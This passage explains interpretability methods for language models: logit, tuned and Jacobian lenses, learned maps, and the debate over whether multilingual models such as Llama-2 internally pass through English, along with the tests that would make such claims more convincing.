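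A proof that a map exists doesn't guarantee that researchers can learn it from limited data, or that it will work on new inputs. The learned maps failed when the training and test prompts contained different names. On the model with 410 million parameters, linear maps, which can only rotate or reflect the hidden state, approached perfect accuracy only as the model learned the task. This suggests that linear maps reflect something real about the model. Sutter and colleagues share that intuition but say they can't justify it formally, and they note that even linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model itself. They recommend linear maps if there is reason to think the model stores the relevant information linearly. Otherwise, researchers have to weigh a map's accuracy against its complexity.

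Tests of readability need a restricted translation method, chosen before the researchers look at the task. The logit and Jacobian lenses have little capacity to act as a lookup table, while text autoencoders and word mixtures have more. But a simple lens can miss information that the model stores in a more complicated way.

### English words in non-English tasks

English words sometimes appear in a model's middle layers while it works in other languages. *Do Llamas Work in English?* (Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues, 2024) studied this in Meta's Llama-2, whose training text was 89.7% English. In one task, the model saw four French words with their Chinese translations and then had to translate "fleur". The logit lens showed nothing relevant in the first half of the layers. Around the middle, the English word "flower" appeared, and the Chinese word overtook it only near the end. The pattern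 was similar in models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters.

Wendler and colleagues propose that the middle layers represent concepts that don't belong to any language, and that these concepts lie closer to English words than to Chinese ones because of the training text. "Flower" would then be the nearest label for one of these concepts. A popular alternative interpretation is that the model works in English and translates at the end.

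There is evidence of some bias toward English in models' hidden states. *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?* (2025) checks, for example, whether the English word "vegetables" appears in the hidden states when a model writes "groenten" in a Dutch sentence. Of the models it compares, Gemma-2-27b goes through English most, and the more multilingual Aya-23-35B does so less. But the preferred language need not be English. *What Language(s) Does Aya-23 Think In?* (2025) cites earlier work in which models adapted to Japanese defaulted to their dominant training language.

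*LangFIR* (2026) and *Separating Syntax from Language* (2026) both cite patching studies in which researchers could change either the concept or the language without changing the other. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) replaced one language's features in the late layers with another's, which made words in the new language rank much higher. These results fit Wendler and colleagues' interpretation. But researchers could also change the output language separately in a model that worked internally in English and translated late.

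The answer also depends on the method. Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut (2026), in *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?*, applied three methods to the same hidden states. The logit lens detected the most English. The tuned lens favored the languages of the task, as its training objective would suggest, and Wendler and colleagues had avoided it for that reason. The third method models how the hidden states of each language are distributed and checks which distribution a new state fits best, without using the vocabulary. It also detected much less English than the logit lens, especially between 50% and 75% of the way through the layers. The methods agreed more on highly multilingual models such as Apertus.

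The idea of shared concepts also has limits. *Beyond Linear Concepts* (2026) measured the overlap between English and Mandarin and found almost none beyond chance in GPT-2, but more in the multilingual Llama and Qwen models. *Double Trouble* (2026) compared English-only models with models that had also learned a second language. It aligned each pair of models using 3,000 common English words, then checked where 1,000 other English concepts lay on 50 contrasts, such as red versus white. The bilingual models differed from the English-only models more than the English-only models differed from one another. The same English term, such as "wedding dress", may therefore stand for somewhat different content in two models.

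Suppose researchers keep only the direction for "flower" and the model still writes the Chinese word. This would be expected whether the direction represents the English word or a language-independent concept, so the retained performance doesn't show which it represents. A better test would use words whose English translations have an extra meaning. For example, the French word "ressort" can mean a coil spring. If the model goes through the English word "spring", it should sometimes write the Chinese word for the season, a mistake that a language-independent concept of a coil should not cause.

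### Evidence that would strengthen a claim

Swaps are most convincing when researchers write down the expected answers beforehand, including the answers that should stay the same. They are also more convincing when the expected answer is unlikely to appear by chance. Most animals have zero, two, four, six or eight legs, so a swap that merely disrupts the model could easily change its answer from "8" to "6". A swap of countries that produces the right capital out of nearly 200 is much harder to explain by chance.

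Researchers can guard against fitting the method to the test by choosing the lens, the layers and the number of words on one set of questions, then applying them unchanged to tasks with different names and wording. In Sutter and colleagues' experiments, changing the names was enough to show that the flexible maps' perfect scores did not reflect a discovery.

Researchers can search for rare failures by looking for prompts on which the ablated model and the original disagree most, or by starting from cases where two descriptions of a direction predict different answers, as with the octopus. This can find a problem that 3,000 random prompts would probably miss. If the search finds nothing, how much that tells them depends on how thorough it was, so they should report how many prompts they tried and how they chose them.

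Agreement between readouts also helps, provided that the methods don't share weaknesses. The logit, tuned and Jacobian lenses all depend on the vocabulary, so all three may give a concept the same misleading label. A probe doesn't depend on the vocabulary, so its agreement with a lens is more informative. In the octopus example, the lens would print "spider" but a good probe for spiders would find none, so the researchers would know to check what the direction represents.
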